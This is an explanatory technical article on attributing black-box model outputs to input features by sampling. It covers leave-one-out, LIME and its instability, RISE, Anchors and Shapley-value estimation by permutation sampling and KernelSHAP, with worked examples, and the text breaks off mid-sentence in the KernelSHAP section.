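# Explaining black-box AI models by sampling their inputs and outputs

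## Attribution from a model's inputs and outputs alone

In machine learning, attribution means scoring each part of an input by how much it mattered to a model's output. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, an attribution gives a score to the applicant's income, debts, age and other details. Some attribution methods compute these scores from inside the model, using its weights or its gradients (the rates at which the output changes as the inputs change). Sampling-based methods need only the model's inputs and outputs. The analyst runs the model on altered copies of the input and calculates the scores from the differences in output.

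A model is a black box to someone who can only give it inputs and see its outputs. Främling (2020), in *Explainable AI without Interpretable Model*, defines a black-box model as simply a function f that maps inputs x to outputs y. *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning* (2020) adds that people learn how such a model behaves only by interacting with it. A model may be a black box because a company keeps its weights secret, or because it has so many parameters that reading them explains nothing. Sampling works the same way in both cases. It also works on any kind of model, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, counted as a main advantage. For example, a hospital could replace its model with a better one of a different type and keep its explanation tool.

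A query is one input sent to the model, together with the output received. A feature is a unit of input that gets a score, such as a table column, an image region, a word or a sentence.

### What a query returns

How much an analyst can learn from each query depends on what the model returns. The analyst learns the most from a classifier that returns a probability for each class. If the probability of "reject" falls from 0.91 to 0.74 when the analyst changes the applicant's income, that single query measures the effect of the change.

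Many deployed classifiers return only the winning label. Štrumbelj and Kononenko define a classifier broadly enough to include these, by treating the label as a list of probabilities with a 1 for that label and zeros elsewhere. The documentation of lux-explainer, a Python package, recommends the same conversion. But a label carries much less information than a probability. If the probability of "reject" falls from 0.91 to 0.55, the label stays the same and the analyst sees no change. The analyst can recover a graded measurement by sending many altered copies of the input and counting how often the label flips. If it flips for 30 of 100 copies, the measurement is 0.3, but this takes a hundred queries instead of one.

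Large language models reached through an API (the interface through which programs send requests to a hosted model) often return only generated text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and some APIs also return the logarithms of the largest of these probabilities. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists Google's Gemini API as offering up to 20 per position. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, return log probabilities on request. These values can vary even when the prompt stays the same. When they repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the log probabilities fluctuated around their averages, partly because a provider processes each request in a batch with other people's.

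When a model returns only text, repeated sampling can estimate its token probabilities. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes sampling the same prompt up to 16 times and counting how often a given token comes next. This was enough for the paper's method, which required only a rough ranking of probabilities, but it is coarse for attribution. With 16 samples and a true probability of 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of 0.125, so a feature that shifts the probability by 0.05 would be indistinguishable from sampling noise.

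### The question, and the choices behind an answer

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) frames the user's question as which features mattered, and by how much. A local attribution answers this for one input, such as why a particular applicant got a particular result. A global attribution answers it for the model's behaviour across a whole dataset, for instance by measuring how much accuracy drops when someone shuffles the income column. The two answers can easily differ, since an applicant's postcode might hardly matter across ten thousand applications and still decide one of them. The main subject here is local attribution, whose scores hold only near the input they came from.

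Attribution scores describe only the model. If raising the income in a query lowers the probability of rejection, the analyst learns how the model uses that number, but not whether a pay rise would make the applicant a safer borrower.

The analyst has to decide which features to vary, what to replace them with, and how to reduce the model's outputs to one score per feature. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing methods, including most of the well-known ones, fit a similar scheme. That scheme takes the features as given and adds a choice of which quantity to explain, such as a probability or the size of the model's error. Its choices are independent, so an analyst can combine any removal technique with any way of summarising. Many seemingly rival methods are different combinations of the same choices, and some combinations are still unused.

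A mask is a list of ones and zeros that shows which features the analyst keeps (1) and which the analyst replaces (0). For a model that predicts a flat's rent from its floor area, district and number of rooms, the mask (1, 1, 0) keeps area and district and replaces the number of rooms. The set of kept features, S, is called a coalition, a term from game theory. The output the analyst records when only the features in S are kept is written v(S).

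### What replaces a removed feature

Most models need a value for every feature, so "removing" a feature means replacing its value. Several rules for doing so are in use. The table applies them to remove the room count of a one-room flat of 30 square metres.

| Replacement rule | What goes in place of the room count | v(S) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed baseline | Zero, or the average over all flats | f(kept values, baseline) |
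| Draw from other data rows | The room count of a flat picked at random | Average of f(kept values, drawn values) over many draws |
| Draw conditional on the kept features | The room count of a random flat among those of similar size and district | The same average, over matching draws |
| Deletion | Nothing, so the input gets shorter | f(kept values) |
| Generated infill | A value that a separate generative model produces from the kept features | f(kept values, generated values) |

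Deletion is the natural rule for text, since a language model accepts a prompt with a sentence missing, but it doesn't work for the flat. Generated infill suits images, where a generative model can paint over a region with plausible background. The two drawing rules require more queries than a fixed baseline because v(S) becomes an average. With 10 features, removed one at a time, and 100 draws for each, the analyst needs 1,001 queries, compared with 11 for a baseline.

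Removing an input should also leave no trace of its old value, but some popular techniques do leave one. Covert and colleagues note that blurring part of an image leaves large shapes such as mountains recognisable. LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the black box's outputs, has a subtler version of this problem with tables. It replaces a categorical value with a draw from all the *other* values, so the replacement still depends on the value removed.

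The rules differ most in how they treat the data distribution, the probability distribution from which the model's training inputs came. It covers how often each *combination* of values occurs as well as how often each value does. Six-room flats are common, and so are flats of 30 square metres, but a six-room flat of 30 square metres is close to impossible. Such a flat is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one unlike those the model was trained on. Drawing from other rows will eventually produce one because the draw ignores the floor area, while drawing conditional on the kept features mostly avoids this. Sarpong and Commey note that the two rules give the same v(S) for every coalition only when the features are independent of one another, which real columns seldom are.

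Främling warns that random replacement values can produce inputs that are impossible in reality or far from any training example. A common case is a category stored as several yes/no columns, only one of which may be "yes" at a time. Replacing those columns separately can make a customer both married and single. The model still returns a number for such a customer, but it may be little evidence of how the model treats real customers.

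Some researchers would therefore build the data distribution into the definition of attribution. Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, require that a given dataset's distribution support the explanation, and find that many methods that use only queries fail this requirement. Covert and colleagues also favour conditional draws, which they consider the only rule consistent with the standard axioms of probability. However, conditional draws need a good estimate of which values occur together, and an outsider with only query access often has no training data to estimate this from. A fixed baseline needs no data, which probably explains much of its popularity.

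### Leave-one-out, and where it fails

The simplest way to turn outputs into scores is to remove one feature at a time and see how far the output falls:

score of feature i = v(all features) − v(all features except i)

This method is called leave-one-out. In work on images it is called occlusion, and it involves covering one patch of the picture with a fixed colour and measuring the drop in the class score. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) traces occlusion to Zeiler and Fergus in 2014. Leave-one-covariate-out, despite its similar name, retrains the model without the feature. It measures how useful a feature is for training a model of that type, which can't be computed by querying the existing model. If two features are near-copies and the existing model uses only one of them, that feature can get a large occlusion score but a small retraining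 score, because a retrained model would use the other copy.

Leave-one-out takes little computation and is easy to explain, and it is still used for language models. *AttriBoT* (2024) applies it to the documents a model reads before responding. A document's score is the log probability of the response given all the documents, minus its log probability with that document removed. This takes one run of the model per document plus one for the full set, which is still too much computation for long contexts, according to the paper. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) scores single tokens, where exact scores for a prompt of n tokens take n evaluations. Its faster method estimates all the scores with a number of evaluations that depends on the allowed error, not the prompt length, provided the model is stable in a sense the paper defines. But the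 method requires backpropagation through the model, so people without access to the model's internals can't use it.

A more serious problem than the amount of computation is that leave-one-out can miss important features. Suppose the output is 1 when either of two features is present, and 0 only when both are missing. If both are present, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so each scores zero, even though together they fully determine the output. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used this example, in the form "1 OR 1", against the general explanation methods of their day. Only a query that removes both features together would reveal the mistake, and leave-one-out never includes that query.

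Redundancy of this kind is common in real inputs. *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (2019) gives the example of a photograph of two zebras. Either animal's stripes are enough for the class "zebra", so painting one of them out doesn't change the score. Documents also repeat each other, which can make attribution scores misleading. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adds a rule to AttriBoT's scores: when removing a passage causes no drop, the passage counts as something the model already knew from training. If two passages state the same fact, and either is enough for the response, both could score zero, and the rule would wrongly attribute the fact to training instead of to the passages.

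A more careful replacement rule, which draws the removed feature's value conditional on the remaining features, doesn't help and can make things worse. Suppose a model uses only feature 1, and feature 2 always equals feature 1 in the data. If we remove feature 1 and draw its value conditional on feature 2, we get the original value back, so feature 1 scores zero even though it is the only feature the model uses.

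When features work jointly, leave-one-out errs the other way. Sarpong and Commey use the model f = x1 · x2 at the point (1, 1) to show how attributions vary with the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), removing either input takes the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1 and the scores add up to 2, twice the actual change in output. With a baseline of (1, 0), the scores for the same model and prediction become 0 and 1.

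To account for redundancy between features, the analyst can remove them in groups as well as one at a time. A set of d features has 2^d subsets, which is 1,024 for ten features and over a million for twenty, so with more than a handful of features the analyst has to sample the subsets. One way to use the sample is to fit a simple surrogate model to randomly masked inputs. Another is to average a feature's effect over the different orders in which features can be added, which gives its Shapley value.

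### A running example

To compare notions of importance it helps to have a model small enough to work by hand. Främling supplies one:

y = (√x1 + x2²) / 2

Both inputs and the output lie between 0 and 1. The point to explain is (0.1, 0.2), where √0.1 ≈ 0.316 and 0.2² = 0.04, so y = 0.178. The formula has no training data, so every pair of input values in this range is legitimate.

The two inputs contribute separately, so, unlike in the OR example, the effect of changing one does not depend on the value of the other. The square root rises steeply near zero and then flattens out, while the square is almost flat near zero and steepens towards 1. The following sections score this same point by several notions of importance, which do not all rank x1 and x2 the same way.

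## Random masking and local linear models

A surrogate model is a simple formula that the analyst fits to the black box's outputs and interprets in place of the black box. It is usually a weighted sum, in which each feature's weight, or slope, is the change in output per unit change in that feature. A weighted sum fits most models poorly across all inputs, but many curved functions are nearly straight over a short distance, so the analyst fits the sum only to inputs near the one being explained.

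*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the best-known method of this kind. One of the paper's examples is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism".

### The steps of LIME

To explain the classifier's output for one post, with each distinct word as a feature, the analyst does the following:

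1. Draw masks at random. The original version first draws how many words to keep and then which ones.
2. Build a perturbed post from each mask by deleting the words marked 0. For a photograph, the features are superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), and LIME greys out the removed ones.
3. Query the classifier with each perturbed post and record the probability of "Atheism".
4. Give each query a weight that is larger the closer the perturbed post is to the original.
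5. Fit a weighted sum of at most K words to the recorded probabilities.
6. Read off the coefficients. A word with a positive coefficient raises the probability of "Atheism", and a word with a negative one lowers it.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(zᵢ) · (f(zᵢ) − g(mᵢ))² + Ω(g)

where mᵢ is a mask, zᵢ is the perturbed input built from it, f is the black box, and g(m) = w₀ + w₁m₁ + … + w_d m_d. The squared term is the surrogate's error on one query. Ω is a penalty for complexity, which here is zero for up to K features and infinite for more. Solving this exactly is intractable, so LIME first picks K features with Lasso (a regression whose penalty sets small coefficients to zero) and then refits those K by ordinary weighted least squares.

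The weight π comes from a kernel, a function that falls as distance grows:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance between the original input x and the perturbed one, and σ is the kernel width. A query at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2σ gets 0.02. A small σ therefore makes the fit depend mostly on perturbed inputs close to x, while a very large σ gives all queries about the same weight.

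The newsgroup classifier classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. But for the post that Ribeiro and colleagues examined, LIME's top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that wasn't apparent from its accuracy score.

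Deleting words also leaves broken sentences, so *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to fill the gaps.

### What a mask coefficient measures

Each coefficient in this regression measures the difference in output between having a feature present and having it absent, averaged over combinations of the other features, so LIME can find redundant features that leave-one-out misses. In the earlier "1 OR 1" example, an equally weighted fit to all four possible masks gives each feature a coefficient of 0.5, instead of the zero that leave-one-out gives.

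A narrow kernel can undo this. Suppose D² is the number of removed features. Each coefficient drops to 0.27 at σ = 1, and to about one ten-millionth at σ = 0.25, where the mask that removes both features has almost no weight. So LIME with a very narrow kernel reduces to leave-one-out and has the same blind spot.

A mask coefficient also measures the effect of restoring a removed input, rather than the model's slope at the original point. In the running example, y = (√x1 + x2²)/2 at the point (0.1, 0.2), replacing removed inputs with zero gives coefficients of 0.158 for x1 and 0.02 for x2. These are the same at any kernel width, because the two inputs contribute separately and the weighted sum fits all four masks perfectly. The 0.158 is the whole effect of raising x1 from 0 to 0.1, which is an average slope of 1.58. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that when an image model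 is smooth, a superpixel's coefficient similarly resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients, which average the model's slope along the path from the replacement image to the original. The score therefore depends on the replacement colour as well as the photograph.

Changing the kernel also changes what importance means. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) points out that KernelSHAP, a way of estimating Shapley values, is the same regression with a different weighting and no penalty.

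### How kernel width reverses a ranking

When the inputs are numbers, the analyst can skip the masks, draw values of x1 and x2 near the original point, and fit the weighted sum to the values themselves. The coefficients are then true slopes. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the kernel is flat. Every draw within a distance r of (0.1, 0.2) on both axes counts equally, as long as it lies between 0 and 1, and no other draw counts at all. With many draws, least squares gives these slopes:

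| Reach r of the neighbourhood | Slope for x1 | Slope for x2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close to 0 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 (the whole square) | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The first row shows the gradient, which is 1/(4√x1) = 0.79 with respect to x1 and x2 = 0.20 with respect to x2. By this measure, x1 matters about four times as much as x2. Over the whole square, x2 matters more because the steep part of the square root makes up little of the range. The ranking reverses at a reach of about 0.7.

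Each ranking is correct for a different question. Someone who can change the inputs only slightly needs the first row, and someone who can set them anywhere between 0 and 1 needs the last. But LIME users seldom choose σ with such a question in mind, and they usually have no formula to check the result against. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) looked for a principled way to choose σ but left the problem open. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still describes the choice as difficult, particularly when there are many features.

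LIME's standard version for tables doesn't approach the gradient as the kernel width shrinks. It sorts each column into bins, by default four holding equal shares of the training data, and the surrogate's inputs record only whether each drawn value falls in the same bin as the original. If the kernel is extremely narrow, every draw with any weight falls in the original's bins. Those draws all give the surrogate the same inputs, so it becomes a constant.

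Garreau and von Luxburg derived the coefficients that tabular LIME converges to when the black box is linear. Each one equals the model's true slope for that feature multiplied by a factor that depends on the kernel width, the edges of the bin and the distribution of the draws. Features that the model ignores therefore get a coefficient of zero, but the factor varies from feature to feature. The model f = 10x1 − 10x2, which ignores its eight other inputs, has two slopes of equal size, but LIME gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1 at a kernel width of 1. When they set the width to 0.53, the coefficient for x2 vanished, although the model had not changed.

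The factor is the difference between the feature's mean value inside the original's bin and its mean value outside it, both weighted by the kernel. If the bin is in the middle of the range, the draws outside it lie on both sides. At one particular kernel width, the high and low draws balance, the two means are equal, and the feature disappears from the explanation. More queries don't bring it back, because the coefficient converges to zero.

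### Instability across random seeds

The masks are random, so two runs of LIME on the same input can produce different scores. Researchers often compare the runs with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both runs' top lists divided by the number in either. Two top-five lists that share four features have an index of 4/6, or 0.67. The index ignores order within the lists, unlike the average rank correlation between pairs of runs, which *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) uses instead.

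Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 queries per run and a random forest as the black box. Only three features were in the top five every time. In a harder test, the black box was a neural network that predicted sepsis from 25 measurements at 24 time points, or 600 features. The average Jaccard index for the top five was 0.26 on one test case and 0.18 on another, so a clinician who ran LIME twice on the same prediction would have seen mostly different top features.

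For images, Tan and colleagues traced much of the problem to the kernel. With 20 superpixels and LIME's default kernel width for images, 0.25, a mask that removes one superpixel gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a mask that removes ten gets about 10⁻⁷⁰. Random masks remove around half the superpixels, and only about 2 in 100,000 remove one or none, so nearly every query contributes almost nothing to the fit. LIME's default regression also has a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero, and with so little weight on the data, the penalty dominates. The coefficients LIME uses to rank the superpixels are therefore tiny and noisy. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the Jaccard index for the top 20 superpixels was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 queries, and switching the kernel off made the explanations more stable.

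These results are consistent with the theory. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for linear models, the random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of queries n grows. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derived a formula for the values that text coefficients take when there are many queries. But the number needed can be far more than anyone would run. More queries reduce the random error, but not the effect of kernel width.

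Several fixes appeared between 2019 and 2023. Each time Zhou and colleagues' S-LIME adds a feature to the explanation, it runs a statistical test of whether the leading candidate would probably still lead with fresh draws, and draws more samples if not. This raised the top-five index in the sepsis test to 1.0 and 0.78, but used up to 100,000 queries per explanation, compared with 1,000 for plain LIME. *BayLIME* (2020) adds prior knowledge to the regression so that the result depends less on the particular draws, and reports better consistency between runs.

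GLIME builds the kernel into the sampling by drawing masks close to the original image more often and weighting all draws equally. In the long run, this gives the same coefficients as LIME. Tan and colleagues report stable explanations from 200 to 400 queries. But at a width of 0.25, their sampling formula removes each superpixel with a probability of about one in ten million, so nearly all of a few hundred draws would be the untouched photograph. If the experiments followed the formula as written, those runs would agree mainly because they contained almost no information.

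Avoiding random sampling is also an easy way to get stable explanations. DLIME, a 2019 variant, picks neighbours from the training data by clustering, so every run gives the same answer. *ITL-LIME* (2025) also uses real data rows and reports a Jaccard index of 1.0 throughout, compared with 0.79 for LIME and 0.97 for S-LIME in one of its tests. But a stable explanation may still be wrong, and both methods need data that an outsider seldom has.

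Measurements from 2026 show that the problem persists but varies a lot by setting. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran several methods 50 times on each of 50 cases from four tabular datasets. For each case, they counted how many top features had scores that stayed clearly apart from one another across runs. With a random forest as the black box, SHAP (a family of Shapley-value methods) did at least as well as LIME on every case in two datasets, and on 74% and 96% of cases in the other two. LIME usually beat a baseline that assigned random scores, but on three datasets the baseline matched or beat it in 10% to 20% of cases.

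LIME looks more stable in *Inpainting Insights* (2026), which ran it ten times on each of 100 images with the superpixels held fixed. The paper took the ten superpixels with the largest average scores and measured how closely the runs agreed on their ranking. Agreement averaged 0.889, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.852 and 0.723 for two variants that fill removed regions with generated content. LIME's score is far above the 0.4 that Tan and colleagues found, but the two numbers measure different things, and the higher one leaves out the weak superpixels, whose ranking is most affected by noise. A user can check how stable LIME is for a particular model by running it several times and seeing how much the results vary.

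### Whether the explanation describes the model or the surrogate

Even a perfectly stable coefficient is part of the surrogate, not the black box, so a critic can reasonably say that LIME explains a formula the analyst made up. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who favours models simple enough to read directly, made a general version of this objection in 2019, arguing that explanations added after training can be unfaithful to what the model computes.

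Ribeiro and colleagues anticipated the problem. They accepted that a model may be too curved for any weighted sum to describe it, even close to the input, and proposed estimating the surrogate's accuracy on the sampled queries and showing it to the user. The usual measure is

R² = 1 − Σ π(zᵢ)(f(zᵢ) − g(mᵢ))² / Σ π(zᵢ)(f(zᵢ) − f̄)²

where f̄ is the weighted average output. An R² of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces every output, and 0 means that it does no better than a constant. In the model with two redundant features, the equal-weight fit has an R² of 0.67. The missing third is a sign that the features interact, which the two coefficients of 0.5 don't reveal.

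A low R² is a useful warning. Tan and colleagues found that LIME's R² on photographs was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, so anyone who checked it would have known to discard the explanation. But a high R² doesn't show that the neighbourhood was the right one. Over the whole square, the surrogate for the running example has an R² of 0.95 and predicts 0.19 at the point (0.1, 0.2), where the true output is 0.178. Yet it ranks x2 above x1, the reverse of the order given by the gradient at that point. R² also measures fit only on the sampled queries, many of which may be unlike any real input.

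Another useful check is to compare the surrogate's prediction at the original input with the model's. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that for tabular LIME the two generally differ, even when the black box is linear and is queried many times.

Some direct evidence shows that LIME finds the features a model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words for any one review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. But the classifiers were logistic regressions and decision trees, which are much simpler than the models people most need LIME to explain. A surrogate also can't represent a reason that its features leave out. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of important superpixels would explain that label, because the tone is everywhere in the picture.

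### Masking without a surrogate

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko published in 2018, avoids the surrogate altogether. It draws thousands of random masks for a photograph, queries the classifier with each masked copy, and averages the masks, weighting each by the probability that the classifier gave to the class in question. The score of a pixel is

S(pixel) ≈ (1 / (N·p)) · Σ f(zᵢ) · mᵢ(pixel)

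where N is the number of masks and p is the average share of the picture that a mask keeps. In effect this is the model's average output over the masks that keep the pixel. RISE makes each mask by switching the cells of a coarse grid on or off at random, enlarging the grid smoothly to the size of the picture and shifting it by a random amount. It therefore needs no superpixels, and it has no kernel width to set.

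Because RISE does not fit a regression, only the differences between its scores carry information. Suppose a model outputs 1 when either of two regions is visible, and masks keep each region half the time. Each of the two regions then scores 1, but a third region that the model ignores still scores 0.75, because the output averages 0.75 whether or not that region is visible. With few masks, noise can obscure these differences. RISE scores also depend on how the analyst draws the masks and what replaces the hidden pixels. For this reason, Sarpong and Commey group RISE with LIME and occlusion as methods whose results depend on the choice of perturbations.

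Anchors, a 2018 method by the same three researchers who created LIME, gives a rule instead of scores. It searches for a small set of features that almost guarantees the prediction when everything else varies. For a rejected loan application, the anchor might be "income below 20,000 and an earlier default". To test a candidate rule, the method fixes those features, draws the others at random, queries the model, and counts how often the answer is still "reject". A candidate qualifies if that share is above a threshold such as 95%, and the method ranks qualifying rules by how many applicants they cover. Anchors needs only labels, so it suits classifiers that return no probabilities. The rule also shows which inputs it covers, which a LIME coefficient does not. However, the 95% holds only for the distribution from which the method drew the other features, and an input close to the model's decision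 boundary may need a rule so specific that it covers very few other applicants.

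## Shapley values estimated by sampling

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how a group should divide its joint winnings when some members contribute more than others. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* treats a model's features as the players and its prediction as the payoff, so the same formula can divide the prediction among the features. A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which features can be added, starting from none, whereas leave-one-out measures the effect only when every other feature is present.

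### The value function and the formula

The calculation uses v(S) for every coalition S, from the empty one to the full set. Game theorists call v the value function. In attribution, v(S) is usually the expected output when the model gets the real values of the features in S and random values for the rest:

v(S) = average of f(values from x for S, random values for the other features)

v is the model's average output when no features keep their real values, and its output for x when all of them do. The random values for the other features can be drawn independently of the features in S or conditionally on them.

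For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that leave out i. Features can be added in n! different orders, and the fraction is the share of those orders in which the features in S, and no others, come before i.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the "1 OR 1" example to show the difference this makes. If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average output is 0.75. Learning that either input is 1 raises the expected output to 1, and learning the other adds nothing. Each input comes first in half the orders, so each scores 0.125, whereas leave-one-out gave zero.

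### The axioms

Shapley started from four requirements, or axioms, and proved that only this formula satisfies all of them.

| Axiom | Requirement | What it gives the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency | The scores add up to v(all features) − v(no features) | The scores are in the units of the output and account for the whole gap between this prediction and the average one |
| Symmetry | Two features with the same effect in every coalition get the same score | Neither of two interchangeable features can take all the credit |
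| Dummy | A feature that never changes v scores zero | Irrelevant columns stay out of the explanation |
| Additivity | The scores for a sum of two value functions are the sums of their scores | A random forest's scores are the averages of its trees' scores |

Additivity simplifies calculation, but a loan applicant has no obvious reason to require it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derives the same formula using a result that H. P. Young proved in 1985. It replaces additivity with consistency, which requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature's effect rises or stays the same in every coalition. The paper also introduced the name SHAP.

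Giving up an axiom allows other scores, such as the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally and gives up efficiency. Suppose a model multiplies three inputs, all equal to 1, and the baseline is zero. Each input has an effect of 1 when both others are present, which is one coalition in four, and no effect otherwise. Each Banzhaf value is therefore 0.25, and the three add up to 0.75. The Shapley values are 1/3 each and add up to the full change of 1. An equally weighted regression on all possible masks also gives Banzhaf values, so LIME with its kernel switched off approximately computes them.

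### The running example

In the running example, y = (√x1 + x2²)/2 at the point (0.1, 0.2). If both inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, √x1 averages 2/3 and x2² averages 1/3. The value function is then:

- v(neither) = (0.667 + 0.333)/2 = 0.5
- v(x1 only) = (0.316 + 0.333)/2 = 0.325
- v(x2 only) = (0.667 + 0.04)/2 = 0.353
- v(both) = 0.178

Adding x1 first changes the expected output by 0.325 − 0.5 = −0.175, and adding it second changes it by 0.178 − 0.353 = −0.175. Its Shapley value is therefore −0.175. The same calculation gives −0.147 for x2, and the two add up to 0.178 − 0.5 = −0.322.

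The order makes no difference here because the inputs don't interact. *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2014) showed that in any such model, a feature's score is its effect minus its average effect.

With a baseline of zero for both inputs, the Shapley values become 0.158 and 0.02, the same as the mask coefficients in the previous section, and both signs flip. An x1 of 0.1 is above zero but well below average, so it raises the output relative to the zero baseline and lowers it relative to the earlier one. Both sets of scores satisfy the same four axioms, and a user who sees only "x1: −0.175" needs to know the baseline to interpret it.

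### Permutation sampling

Twenty features have 1,048,576 coalitions, and each v(S) is itself an average over random values. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 algorithm avoids computing any of these averages separately. To score feature i for the input x:

1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Draw a random input w, for example another row of the dataset.
3. Build an input that takes feature i and everything before it in the order from x, and everything after it from w.
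4. Build a second input that differs only in taking feature i from w.
5. Query the model with both and record the difference in output.
6. Repeat m times and average the differences.

Suppose the analyst is scoring the number of rooms in a flat, and the random order is district, rooms, area. The first input combines the flat's own district and room count with another flat's area. The second combines the flat's own district with the other flat's room count and area.

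Each difference is a noisy estimate of the Shapley value because both the order and the draw of w are random. Averaging reduces both kinds of noise, so the analyst doesn't need hundreds of draws of w for each coalition. The average of m differences is unbiased, and its standard error is σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of a single difference.

This algorithm uses two queries per feature per repetition, so 200 repetitions for 20 features take 8,000 queries. The analyst can nearly halve that by using each order for every feature. This means querying the model at w, then switching the features to their values in x one at a time and querying again after each switch. Each order takes 21 queries and gives one difference for each of the 20 features, so 200 orders take 4,200 queries. If single differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of each feature's estimate is 0.2/√200,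 or about 0.014. Halving this error would take four times as many queries.

Whether 0.014 is small enough depends on how close the scores are, and the two scores in the running example are only 0.029 apart. With 20 random orders, the estimates would rank x1 and x2 correctly about 75% of the time, and with 200, about 98% of the time. All of this noise comes from the draws of w, since the order has no effect in that model. With a fixed baseline, a single order would give the exact scores.

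Štrumbelj and Kononenko also calculated a worst case. If the output is a probability, a single difference lies between −1 and 1, so its variance is at most 1. Getting 99% of the scores within 0.01 of their true values then takes about 65,000 repetitions per feature, no matter how many features there are. Real models need fewer. For the hardest model to explain on each of their 23 datasets, the variances of all the features added up to between 0.14 and 1.62, even though one dataset had 279 features. If each feature gets repetitions in proportion to its variance, a total of 1.62 means about 107,000 repetitions for the whole explanation at the same precision. Models that had learned little needed the fewest repetitions because their output hardly varied.

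Their 2014 version estimates each feature's variance from some initial draws, then assigns each new draw to the feature whose expected error it would reduce most. It also replaces ordinary random numbers with a Sobol sequence, which spreads the draws more evenly. Both changes reduced the error for a given number of draws, but the adaptive allocation helped much more. Adaptive allocation samples for one feature at a time, so it doesn't reduce computation by using each order for every feature. It is therefore most useful when a few features account for most of the variance.

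### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the Shapley values with one regression. It is LIME's regression with no complexity penalty and no kernel width to choose. The weight of a coalition with s of the n features is

π(s) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of size s. The weight is infinite for the empty coalition and the full one, which means that the surrogate must match the model's output on both. Its intercept is therefore v(no features), and its coefficients add up to v(all features) − v(no features).

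The table shows the weights for 20 features. The last column is the share of the total weight, leaving out the two infinite ones.

| Features kept | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or 19 | 40 | 0.05 | 30% |
| 2 or 18 | 380 | 0.0028 | 16% |
| 5 or 15 | 31,008 | 0.000016 | 8% |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.000001 | 3% |

Unlike LIME's kernel, the Shapley kernel gives equal weight to a mask that keeps only one feature and a mask that removes only one, because a feature's effect on its own counts as much toward its Shapley value as its effect when added last.

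It may seem surprising that a regression can reproduce an average over orders. To see why it does, take two features i and j, and move a small amount from the coefficient βⱼ to βᵢ. The surrogate's prediction changes only for coalitions that contain one of the two features and not the other. These coalitions come in pairs, T ∪ {i} and T ∪ {j}, where T contains neither feature. At the best fit, the small move has no first-order effect on the weighted error, which gives

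βᵢ − βⱼ = Σ π(|T| + 1) · (v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j})) / Σ π(|T| + 1)

So the difference between the coefficients of i and j is a weighted average of how much the output changes when i replaces j. Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the one for i gives an average of the same form, with weights |T|! · (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)!. The Shapley kernel is proportional to these weights, so any two coefficients differ by the same amount as the corresponding Shapley values. The coefficients and the Shapley values also have the same total, so each coefficient equals its Shapley value.

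The exact fit needs all 2ⁿ coalitions. In practice, KernelSHAP queries the empty and full coalitions and then samples the others. The analyst draws a size s with probability proportional to 1/(s(n − s)), picks a random coalition of that size, and estimates v for it. The draws already follow the kernel, so the regression gives them equal weight. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write the solution as

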